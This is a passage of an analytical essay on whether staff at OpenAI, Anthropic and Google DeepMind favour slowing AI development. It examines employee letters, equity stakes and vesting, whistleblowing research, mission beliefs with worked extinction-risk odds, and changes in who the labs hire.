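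| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | 573 current Google staff (0.3%) and 93 at OpenAI (1%) | Refuse surveillance and autonomous killing; both companies' leaders | Low; about half stayed anonymous | Altman agreed; Google was in talks with the Pentagon | Both companies signed Pentagon deals |
| Google letter on classified work, April 2026 | More than 600 current staff (0.3%) | Reject all classified work; Google's chief executive | Moderate; no threat to resign | Wanted narrower limits | Google signed for "any lawful purpose" |
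| DeepMind union drive, from May 2026 | Members' number unknown; about 1,200 staff covered | Limits on military use, an ethics body, a right to refuse; DeepMind's managers | Moderate; organisers speak anonymously | Refused voluntary recognition, agreed to talks | Ballot expected soon |

In all seven actions, staff pushed for some form of restraint or oversight, and in most they wanted more of it than their managers did. None of the seven actions called for a company to train its next model more slowly. Employees have challenged management over who uses AI and who may speak about it, but they spoke up about the pace of AI development in large numbers only in July 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with them.

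One explanation is that few employees want their own company to slow down. Another is that a military contract is much easier to organise against. It has a named customer and a signing date, and cancelling it leaves the rest of the business intact. The pace of development results from hundreds of decisions about computing power, hiring and release dates, and slowing it would hurt the company's main business. Staff who are equally worried about both might therefore still write letters only about military contracts.

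Treating the people who sign letters as a sample of the workforce would be a bigger mistake. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 want it to slow down, 600 are content with the current pace, and 300 want it to go faster. If 60 of the cautious employees publish a letter, the public sees 60 names for caution and none against, although nine in ten employees don't want the lab to slow down. The other groups have less reason to write a letter, because the 600 have nothing to ask for and the 300 can expect competition to bring much of the speed they want.

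If the board then announced a year's pause, the other 900 would have a reason to organise. The board would have had no warning of this from years of letters asking for restraint. Employees write public letters when they dislike what their company is doing, so while managers are racing, most letters will come from people who want restraint.

The letters are also biased in the opposite direction, because some critics stay hidden. A DeepMind employee whose contract forbids criticism for life may agree with a letter and still not sign it, and the four current OpenAI employees who signed "Right to Warn" did so anonymously. Critics are more likely than contented colleagues to organise, but no one can tell from the letters alone which bias is larger.

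A secret ballot largely avoids both problems, because satisfied staff can vote no and critics do not have to identify themselves. DeepMind's vote will be a better measure of opinion than any of these letters, at least if turnout is high. But the vote will be on union recognition, and an employee could vote yes because of Gaza, surveillance or holiday pay and still want the next Gemini model as soon as possible.

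## Do equity stakes push staff toward speed?

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic typically own part of the company, so a slowdown could cost them money. A lab's share price depends on what investors expect it to earn, and much of that will have to come from models that do not exist yet. If the company builds those models later than planned, or lets a rival build them first, investors will pay less for its shares. Everyone who holds equity then becomes poorer, whether or not they supported the slowdown.

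Anthropic's share-offering documents suggest that the loss could be large. As Mowshowitz reads them, the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The July signatories wanted the tools to slow this kind of automated research. Gerry Tsoukalas of Oxford's business school says in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) that the company's valuation "assumes it wins at absolutely everything".

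The effect on an employee also depends on whether their equity has vested and whether they can sell it.

| Holding | If the company's value falls | If the employee leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Vested and saleable | Loses value, unless the employee has already sold | The employee keeps it |
| Vested but not yet saleable | Loses value, and the employee can't get out | The employee normally keeps it, but has to wait to sell |
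| Unvested | Loses value | The employee usually loses all of it |

The share price (middle column) gives staff a reason to want more speed and to oppose a slowdown. Unvested stock (last column) gives them a reason not to defy management, because managers can dismiss them. Staff with a lot of unvested stock will be as reluctant to resist managers who want to slow down as managers who want to race, so unvested stock keeps them close to the baseline.

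### An employee with $5 million

Suppose an employee has $5 million in equity and no other savings. If the company slows down alone, it loses 40% of its value because customers and researchers move to its rivals. If all the leading companies slow down together, it loses only 10%, because its profits are delayed but not lost to rivals. The table shows the employee's loss, ignoring tax, before and after selling half the equity.

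| | Company slows alone | All companies slow together |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million in equity | $2 million | $500,000 |
| $2.5 million in equity, $2.5 million in cash | $1 million | $250,000 |

Selling half the equity halves the loss from either kind of slowdown. A unilateral slowdown still costs four times as much as a coordinated one, so an employee has a financial reason to prefer a coordinated one even after selling half. But losing $1 million probably matters less to someone with $2.5 million in the bank than losing $2 million does to someone with nothing in the bank.

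Recent hires paid in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, can be more exposed than these figures imply. If a share trades at $83, an early employee who can buy it for $3 has a paper profit of $80, and a 10% fall in the share price reduces that profit by about 10%. A newcomer who has to pay $60 has a paper profit of $23, and the same fall reduces it by 36%. A 40% fall would leave the newcomer's options worthless unless the price recovered.

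All this assumes that the employee's opinion affects the outcome, and one more name on a petition hardly ever does. If a signature raises the chance of a unilateral slowdown by one in 10,000, the employee with $5 million loses $200 on average by signing. A purely selfish employee would barely notice that, and would worry much more about annoying the boss. Equity should matter more when staff expect to win, as they did in November 2023 with a share sale pending, or when owning stock gradually changes what they believe.

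### What staff own

OpenAI's employees have sold a lot of stock, some far more than others. In October 2025 current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a company valuation of $500 billion, up from $300 billion, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. Around 600 people sold an average of about $11 million each, and up to 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, according to The American Bazaar, citing the Wall Street Journal. The company then raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026)). In August 2026 it completed another staff sale of roughly $7 billion at the same valuation, according to LongPort's *Pre-IPO Cash-Out*.

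New stock keeps replacing what employees sell. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Staff must wait two years before they can sell, and most current employees joined after mid-2024, so most have probably never sold a share. That would put them in the same position as the employee with $5 million in equity and no cash, though many will hold less.

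Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, confirmed at the 2026 Musk trial that his stake was worth more than $10 million. Musk's lawyers asked about it in cross-examination, presumably to suggest that he had a reason to favour the company. Achiam had also told the jury that at a staff meeting in 2018 he called Musk's rush towards AGI "reckless" and Musk called him a jackass. The American Bazaar reported that colleagues, including Dario Amodei, later gave him a trophy that read "Never stop being a jackass for safety". OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit in 2018, so he had no stock to lose when he objected. His testimony shows that someone with a record of arguing for caution can end up with a large stake, but it doesn't show how the stake affects that person's willingness to keep arguing for it.

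Anthropic's employees own more per head. Cameron reports that the company's filings for the November 2026 share offering list about 1.8 billion employee options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and 1.1 billion other stock awards. At the offering price of $83 a share, staff held an estimated $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of about 5,300 employees, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026).

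The average stake overstates what a typical employee holds, because early hires own so much. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 of them more than $100 million. If so, the typical stake is around $10 million. A 40% fall in a stake that size would still cost most people more than they could save from a salary.

Most of this wealth can't be sold yet. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

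In February 2026 Anthropic was planning an employee tender offer at a valuation of at least $350 billion (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026)). Investors wanted to buy $6 billion of stock but couldn't get that much because employees preferred to wait for the public offering, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Ben's Bites' *Sources*. Waiting paid off, since the offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The decision to wait also suggests that many employees expected the company to keep growing quickly, or at least did not expect anyone to slow it down soon.

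The offering also gave staff votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock for employees who are not co-founders, which carries no right to money and lets them vote only on limited matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

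If the trust's directors ever imposed a costly slowdown, some of the people who could override them would lose money from it. Anthropic's staff might be able to overrule the directors by a vote, if the founders agreed, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to overrule their board in 2023.

### When vested stock was not safe

For several years OpenAI used equity more directly to keep people quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity. OpenAI's documents also allowed it to exclude former employees from tender offers, which would have left them with stock they could not sell.

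Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left that spring. He put his vested equity at about $1.7 million, which was most of what he owned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI that power. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it and said it would not cancel vested stock.

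Nobody is known to have lost any money, but the threat may still have kept some people who signed quiet. It would have silenced complaints about pay or harassment just as well as complaints about safety. The dispute is therefore good evidence that equity can suppress dissent, but very weak evidence about whether employees who hold shares want faster development. The public record is also incomplete, because critics who had signed could not publish their reasons for leaving.

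### Research on stock and dissent

The closest research concerns employees who knew their company was misleading investors. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined whether firms give ordinary staff more stock options while misstating their accounts. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, so employees with options gain as long as nobody finds out.

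The sample covered 663 firms that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. These firms granted 14% more options during the periods of misreporting, according to Fortune (2017). From the start of the violation until its discovery, their grants to rank-and-file staff averaged 2.49% of all shares, compared with 1.62% at similar firms that had not misreported. Among the misreporting firms, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

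In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan found the results intriguing but called the evidence "largely circumstantial". The researchers did not assign options at random. Fast-growing firms grant many options and may also face more pressure to inflate their results. Their staff may stay silent because they believe in the company. A larger option grant also does not prove that managers meant it as a bribe.

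The finding applies best to disclosure. An engineer who knows that a lab has hidden a dangerous test result is in much the same position as an accountant who knows that the reported profits are false, because revealing the truth would reduce the value of their own stock. The finding applies less well to a slowdown because, unlike misreporting, which one person can expose, the pace of development is legal and largely public, and no single engineer can change it.

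Stock could also have the opposite effect. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* points out that shareholders do better in the long run if someone stops a fraud early, so employees with stock might be more willing to report it. It also cites an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), who found that unrestricted stock reduced whistleblowing. Holders of unrestricted stock can sell before the bad news comes out, while people who have to keep their shares for years will lose money when the price collapses. Most of the shares held by Anthropic's staff are locked up until spring, so staff have more reason to care about a hidden danger now than they will once they can sell, though only if they expect it to surface after that.

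*How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) summarises a study suggesting that outside monitors pay closer attention to the quality of a firm's accounts when ordinary employees receive large equity grants. Professional auditors have checked financial accounts for generations, but AI labs are only now promising to hire auditors for model safety, so there is currently much less outside scrutiny to make up for employees who stay silent.

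In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), Margalit and Shayo used a field experiment to test whether owning assets changes what people think. They gave members of a national sample in England substantial sums to invest over six weeks and randomly assigned them to different treatments. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the options study, because people who already liked markets could not choose to become investors.

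Participants who invested in stocks moved to the right on fairness, redistribution and how far success depends on merit rather than luck. According to an earlier draft by Margalit and Shayo (2017), they also became more supportive of privatising national insurance. In that draft, 62% of all participants had never invested in the stock market before. Participants' answers could not have affected the value of their shares, so narrow self-interest can't explain the change.

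An effect like this could make an employee's equity matter even when one signature is worth only $200. Lab employees hold far larger stakes for far longer, which might make the effect stronger. But many of them were comfortable with markets before they were hired, so their views may have less room to change. The experiment also measured opinions about economic policy, not about whether one's own employer should hold back. A more market-friendly engineer might distrust the government rules that a coordinated slowdown would need and still want longer safety tests.

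A related experiment makes it harder to say which way ownership pushes people. Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Shayo gave likely voters randomly assigned Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and paid them to trade for up to seven weeks (*Valuing Peace*, 2018). The traders shifted their votes towards parties more supportive of the peace process. Jha and Shayo attribute this partly to greater awareness of the economic risks of conflict, not to a direct financial reward for voting that way. Staff who own equity in an AI lab may likewise become more careful about whatever they think could destroy its value, which could be a slowdown or an accident.

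### When equity favours caution

A disaster destroys equity as well. In the example, suppose that racing ahead carries some chance of an accident that would wipe out the company, and that slowing down would eliminate that risk. Slowing alone costs 40% of the company's value, so it makes financial sense only if the chance of the accident is above 40%, while the threshold for slowing together is 10%.

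If the employee sells half the equity, those thresholds stay the same for an accident that would ruin only the company. If the accident would also destroy the employee's savings, or kill everyone, the thresholds fall by half, to 20% and 5%, because the slowdown now threatens a smaller part of what the employee would lose in the disaster. Cashing out should therefore make staff more cautious about global catastrophes.

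Employees with equity also have more financial reason to support a coordinated slowdown than a unilateral one. When one company slows alone, its rivals may cause the same disaster anyway. The slowdown then removes only part of the danger, so employees would have to put the risk of catastrophe even higher for it to be in their financial interest. An employee who puts that risk at 20% and has sold no shares could have a financial interest in a coordinated slowdown, but also in racing if the other companies race.

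Staff who have cashed out can also afford to lose their jobs. By June 2026, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out a combined US$14 billion, according to HR Reporter. Someone with several million dollars in the bank can speak publicly or refuse an assignment without worrying about their salary. But the same money makes it easy to retire or found a company, and an employee who is worried about safety but leaves quietly puts no further pressure on the lab.

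Staff have the most money to lose by dissenting just before a share sale, and that risk is lowest just after it. On that reasoning, Anthropic's staff will be freest to object from spring 2027. If AI makes researchers replaceable, as some people expect, staff may become rich enough to dissent at about the time managers no longer need to listen to them.

Donation pledges also seem to limit staff's financial self-interest. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees pledge shares to charity through a programme in which the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at $23 billion, which would attract about $53 billion from the company. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the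 offering price. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so they are not legally binding.

If the estimates are right, employees have pledged less than a tenth of their equity, so on average the pledges do little to reduce their financial interest in the share price. Giving shares away also shifts the loss from a slowdown to charities without reducing it. Suppose an employee pledges $1 million of stock and the company adds $3 million. If the share price then falls by 40%, the employee loses nothing personally on those shares, but charities lose $1.6 million.

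An employee who chose a donation carefully may mind it shrinking more than having to buy a smaller house. Pollard mentions global health and animal welfare among the causes that hope to benefit, and an employee could reasonably think that a higher share price would save lives. The company's own charitable fund adds to this incentive, because it holds 5% of the company and the board may add another 2% each time the value rises by half above a set level. So a pledge weakens greed as a reason for wanting speed, but generosity may replace it. A donor who expects uncontrolled AI to be catastrophic would still have good reason to accept a smaller donation.

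### Anthropic as a test

In July 2026, Anthropic's employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" at the highest rate of the three big labs, although they hold very valuable equity in a company that does little except AI. Several of its co-founders, who have more to lose than almost anyone, also signed. Google's employees signed at the lowest rate, although they are paid in the stock of a company with many other businesses and can sell it on any trading day once it has vested. This is the opposite of the simplest prediction, that staff with more tied up in their lab will be less willing to ask for a slower pace.

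That is enough to reject the idea that a large stake by itself makes employees refuse any talk of slowing down, but not to show that equity has no effect. The comparison covers only three companies, and they differ in much besides equity. Anthropic's staff might have signed at twice the rate if they had held no equity.

The statement was also an easy test, because in the invented example a coordinated slowdown would cost staff only 10% of the value of their shares. Anthropic's shares fell by about that much, from $97.17 to $87.64, over their second and third days of trading. A coordinated slowdown could also help a leading company if it stopped rivals from catching up. Staff with large holdings could therefore sign without having to choose between their money and their opinions.

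Anthropic's employees would have to choose between safety and the value of their equity if someone proposed that the company slow down alone, but no large group of them has publicly asked for that. The closest available test is the October 2025 call to ban superintelligence, since a ban would have badly hurt the labs' valuations. For each employee who signed that call, Anthropic had 91 who signed the July statement, OpenAI had about 88, and Google, where equity depends least on frontier AI, had only about 40. We would expect this pattern if equity made staff willing to support restraint that had little effect on their shares' value and unwilling to support restraint that would lower it a lot. But the pattern depends on just 15 people who signed the ban call, and two or three more or fewer signatures from Google would have changed its ratio a great deal.

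Comparing employees within one company would be much more informative. Early hires at Anthropic got their equity at a tiny fraction of today's price and have far more money at stake than people who joined in 2026, but both groups work for the same managers on the same models. A private survey could ask whether they would accept a six-month delay that no rival would match. If early hires were less willing than newcomers who were equally worried about AI, that would be strong evidence that equity makes staff favour speed.

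## Does belief in the company's mission push staff toward caution?

Belief in the company's mission could explain why Anthropic's staff signed the July 2026 statement at the highest rate despite their equity. Someone who joined Anthropic because they feared what AI could do might accept less money in return for slower AI development. But an employee with the same fear can also conclude that their own lab must build the most powerful models first.

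### Three beliefs about delay

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Hardly anyone at a frontier lab would object to that, but it does not specify how fast to develop AGI. How fast staff want to go depends on which of these beliefs they hold, and how strongly.

- Delay costs lives. Advanced AI will do enormous good, for example by curing diseases, so some people will die waiting for it.
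- Delay saves lives. Advanced AI could kill everyone, and researchers need time to learn how to control it.
- The most careful company should lead. Somebody will soon build advanced AI whatever any one company does, so it is safer if the company that gets there first is the one that takes most care.

Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who opposes a permanent pause, holds something close to the first belief. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, McCoy claimed to be "on the side of eliminating death and disease". Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic makes the case for delay in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith accepts that waiting would postpone real benefits to people alive today, but argues that humanity will be destroyed if safety research doesn't get enough time.

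An employee who believes in both the benefits and the danger can compare them. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Since about 8 billion people are alive, the delay would still save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in 1,300. An employee who puts that chance at 10% should accept the delay even if it removed only a hundredth of the danger. Hope for AI's benefits is therefore a strong reason for speed only if the employee thinks the danger is tiny, or that the delay would not reduce it.

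Many people at Anthropic doubt that a delay by their company alone would reduce the danger. Anthropic says its founders expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and were not confident it would go well. In a passage quoted by the forum commenter kouteiheika, the company calls building such a dangerous technology "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than developers who care less about safety. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026) attributes to Dario Amodei the more ambitious view that a safety-conscious lab that builds the most powerful AI first can also set norms for the others.

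### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter draws on all three beliefs. In it, OpenAI commits to spreading AGI's benefits widely, worries about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and says it must be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough.

To limit the race, OpenAI made the unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but the typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

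Keeping this promise would mean giving up the lead to a rival, which is more than most advocates of caution ask of a company. But the promise applies only if the rival is careful, and OpenAI would decide whether it was. Employees who thought no other lab was as careful as theirs could believe fully in the Charter and never see a rival project that OpenAI had to assist. The promise also doesn't slow OpenAI down when it is ahead.

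In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the clause as a safeguard and said that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. That gives safety researchers another reason to want the next model soon. Willison (2026) noted in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the company cut its formal mission statement in 2024 to a single sentence that does not mention safety.

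Altman's *Our principles* (2026) also omits the promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer stand aside for a safer project, although the Charter was still on its website in June. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That is closer to a coordinated slowdown than to the old promise, which OpenAI could have kept on its own.

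### How both sides defended the mission in 2023

The Charter helps explain how OpenAI's directors and staff could each claim in November 2023 to be defending the mission. In it, OpenAI says that its primary duty is to humanity and that it will consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others build safe AGI. If others can fulfil the mission, the company is replaceable, which supports Toner's remark that even its destruction might fit the mission. The directors' brief merger talks with Anthropic also fit this reading, though OpenAI had promised to assist another developer only if that developer was closer to AGI, and Anthropic was not obviously closer.

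But OpenAI also says in the Charter that it will try to build AGI itself. Staff who gave more weight to that aim could reply that a company with no researchers would do nothing for humanity. Rosie Campbell, the safety researcher, signed the letter because she expected Microsoft to care less about safety, so she was choosing the more careful of two places to do the same research.

Employees who think their company is the most careful have a safety reason to want it to survive and stay ahead. They can oppose almost anything that threatens it, including a costly pause, and sincerely believe they are protecting the public. A board that wants to slow down would have to persuade them that the company is not essential to the mission.

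### Four outcomes, ranked

Carlsmith's odds for an imaginary race between two countries can be adapted to labs. Suppose an employee thinks humanity has a 50% chance of extinction if their own lab builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if everyone goes slowly. If all the labs go fast and the employee's lab has an even chance of winning, the risk is 55%. The table shows the chance of extinction for each outcome and how an employee who cares only about avoiding extinction would rank them.

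| | Rivals fast | Rivals slow |
|---|---|---|
| Own lab fast | 55% (third) | 50% (second) |
| Own lab slow | 60% (worst) | 10% (best) |

This employee would support a treaty that slowed every lab but resist a pause at their own lab alone. Both views come from a wish to avoid extinction and don't require any interest in money.

Axios called the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do. Carlsmith argues that the danger may turn it into a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together and each settles for a hare if the other won't help. In the table, racing while rivals go slowly raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so the employee wants their lab to slow down as soon as the others do. Such employees could make a treaty more stable, because they would object if their own managers cheated.

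Small changes to the odds can alter the employee's view of slowing alone. If the employee decided that their own lab was the more dangerous one, with a 65% risk, racing would carry a risk of 62.5% and slowing alone would reduce it to 60%. If the lab were far behind, with only a one in ten chance of winning, racing would lower the risk only from 60% to 59%, which is a weak reason to keep going.

The ranking also assumes that only the first superintelligence matters. Carlsmith points out that a second lab's failure could add to the danger. If both sides built superintelligence and their failures were independent, the chance that both systems were safe would be 20% (50% times 40%). Racing would then carry an 80% risk, compared with 60% for slowing alone. An employee can therefore think their lab is the most careful and still have good reason to want it to stop.

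A lab that is ahead has another choice, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". If it is six months ahead, it can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind. Staff who oppose dropping out of the race could support this, but they would have to agree with their managers on how large the lead was.

### What employees say about slowing alone

The comments signatories left in July 2026 fit the table fairly well. In *Pacing the Frontier*, Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic writes, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Dylan Moore, who works on robots at OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Leo Gao of OpenAI calls the race "deadly" but says no one is willing to stop alone. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, thinks American labs could coordinate fairly easily and worries much more about a race with China.

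Few if any comments ask the signatory's own employer to go first, but this is weak evidence that signatories oppose a unilateral pause, because the statement was about coordination and people naturally wrote about that. Some also don't seem to think of their own company as the careful one. Swante Scholz worried that Google, their employer, was contributing to the race and making catastrophe more likely.

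Longer essays by staff show more clearly how firmly they hold these views. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explained the decision to take a job there in November 2025. Carlsmith thought that Anthropic was probably good for the world, because it was unusually likely to do useful things such as share evidence of danger and support regulation, and that this outweighed its part in speeding up the race. Carlsmith imagined that the industry would be worse without Anthropic, but was less sure of this than they would have liked. Carlsmith also did not think this was enough to decide whether to work there, since a person can do good inside a harmful organisation.

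Carlsmith also wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race unilaterally and turn to advocacy or published safety research. That outcome is ranked last in the table, so at least one employee who broadly accepts Anthropic's reason for competing would consider it in some circumstances. In the LessWrong comments on the same essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why Carlsmith had not signed the October 2025 call to ban superintelligence. Carlsmith replied that they supported the right kind of global prohibition but were unsure about making it depend on strong public support. Someone who did not sign the call therefore does not necessarily oppose a ban.

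In an interview quoted in the same comments, Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, said he would want to pause if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, the decision would depend on whether a pause could persuade governments and rivals to act, or whether they would laugh at "crazy safety doomers" and carry on.

Karnofsky also helped loosen a unilateral commitment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety measures the company intends to take as its models become more capable. In February 2026 the company adopted a version that moved away from what Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), calls "hard commitments". Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise these if rivals did not make similar ones. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. He expected the new policy to produce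 more safety work, because the old one had distorted the company's planning.

If the old commitments would ever have made Anthropic slow down alone, Karnofsky's advice pushed it toward speed, even though the aim was safety. He influenced the company as one senior employee, not through collective power, but this is still the clearest case of someone at a lab arguing on safety grounds against binding their own company.

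### The researcher who left

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic shortly before the leading labs endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, rejected this reasoning. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, and had signed the July statement. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving the industry because both companies were "gambling with our lives".

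Coxon thought that staff at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He said that Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected no rival to act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). On his account, Anthropic's staff were racing because they took the danger more seriously. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared that competition would lead it to cut corners. He also said that the company's fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and could help to justify pushing ahead.

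Several of Coxon's colleagues agreed with much of what he said but stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe (The Next Web, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Joe Benton, a safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

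Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down". Marks said they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. Marks stays, hoping that safety research will make extinction less likely.

Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger but disagree about what a worried person should do. Coxon asked colleagues to consider more than quitting. He asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions", which they could do together while keeping their jobs.

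Staff who lose faith in their employer may also move to another lab, as Jan Leike did. When he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Lichtenberg recalls, and he now works at Anthropic. Someone who believes that the most careful company should lead has good reason to move to that company, but the move also strengthens a lab that is still racing.

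### What a survey would need to ask

All of these people chose to speak publicly, and most work on safety or have thought about it for years. Marks says that more senior employees tend to be more worried, but an engineer who works on billing software may rarely think about extinction. Carlsmith joined Anthropic expecting to be substantially more worried about losing control of AI than its typical staff member or leader.

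The survey that Nolan cites covers machine learning researchers in general. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts found that the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. These answers show that concern was common in the field before the recent incidents. But we can't infer from them what lab employees want, because people with the same estimate of the danger can reach opposite conclusions about pace, as Coxon and Hubinger did.

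A more useful survey would have staff at every lab anonymously rank the four outcomes in the table, say how large a lead they would be willing to give up, and describe what evidence would make them want to stop even if their rivals did not. If most ranked "all slow" first and "only we slow" last, an employer could expect them to support a treaty but resist a pause by their own lab alone.

### Is the mission an excuse?

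A sceptic could say that "better us than them" is exactly what well-paid people would tell themselves. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies keep going partly because they think somebody else will build the technology if they don't, and partly because they want to make "tons of money" (transcript on openparliament.ca). An employee with both motives may not know which matters more.

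Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed in July, says in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. That is a good answer to the charge that signatories were hyping their products, but it does not rule out rationalisation, because people who have talked themselves into a convenient belief are usually sincere about it.

Anthropic employees have argued about this among themselves. One wrote in a LessWrong comment that equity barely affected their decisions. They thought their social circle, their secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of being "in the know" biased them much more. Another commenter replied that people can't observe everything that influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it. Carlsmith accepted equity too, and admitted that it created a conflict of interest.

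If status and friendship matter more than money, employees who gave away their shares would still be biased, because they would have the same colleagues and the same reasons to think well of them.

Personal sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity, but only for some beliefs. Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, but he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there vested, so he was not professing a fear of AI out of greed. He gave up that money because he had rejected the argument for staying in the AI race, so his choice cannot show whether people who still accept the argument would accept it without the pay.

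Comparing labs would help more. If researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each said that their own company was the most careful, at least two of the groups would be wrong, and the most likely explanation would be that people come to believe in whoever employs them. A better test would be to ask researchers who change companies to rank the labs by how careful they are, both before and after the move. If their ranking changed to favour the new employer, and neither lab's conduct had changed, that would suggest rationalisation.

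Money and the mission can both lead an employee to support a treaty but oppose their own lab slowing down alone, so those positions do not show which one motivates them. The two motives conflict once the other labs have slowed down. Racing would then be very profitable, because a lab that cheated could take its rivals' customers, but on Carlsmith's odds it would also raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. Employees who had kept working only because rivals were racing would want to stop, and would report managers who secretly carried on. If employees instead found a new reason to continue, it would be fair to conclude that fear of less careful rivals had never been their main motive.

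## How does the make-up of the workforce change the direction?

The people who signed the November 2023 letter would make up only about 7% of OpenAI's staff today, even if none of them had left. The company had about 770 employees then and roughly 10,000 on LinkedIn in July 2026. Hiring and departures can therefore greatly change what a lab's staff want, even if no employee changes their mind about money, the mission or the danger.

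### Who works at the labs now

When Joshua Achiam joined OpenAI in 2017, it had about 50 people, mostly doctoral students and recent graduates. He told the jury in the Musk trial that it felt like "an extension of a graduate student lab in a university" (Lopatto and Field, 2026, in The Verge's live coverage). OpenAI was about 15 times as large by the time of the November 2023 letter.

Anthropic also grew fast, from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). At least four in five of the 5,300 had therefore been there for 21 months or less.

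Many of the newcomers probably work in sales. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI, counted the openings on the labs' careers pages in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, becoming the largest category at both. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

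Some of these "sales" jobs are quite technical. Jobs for engineers who help customers use AI made up 11% of all openings at Anthropic and 17% at OpenAI. Google DeepMind advertises few jobs of either kind because Google's sales organisation handles Gemini. DeepMind's staff therefore probably still lean more towards research.

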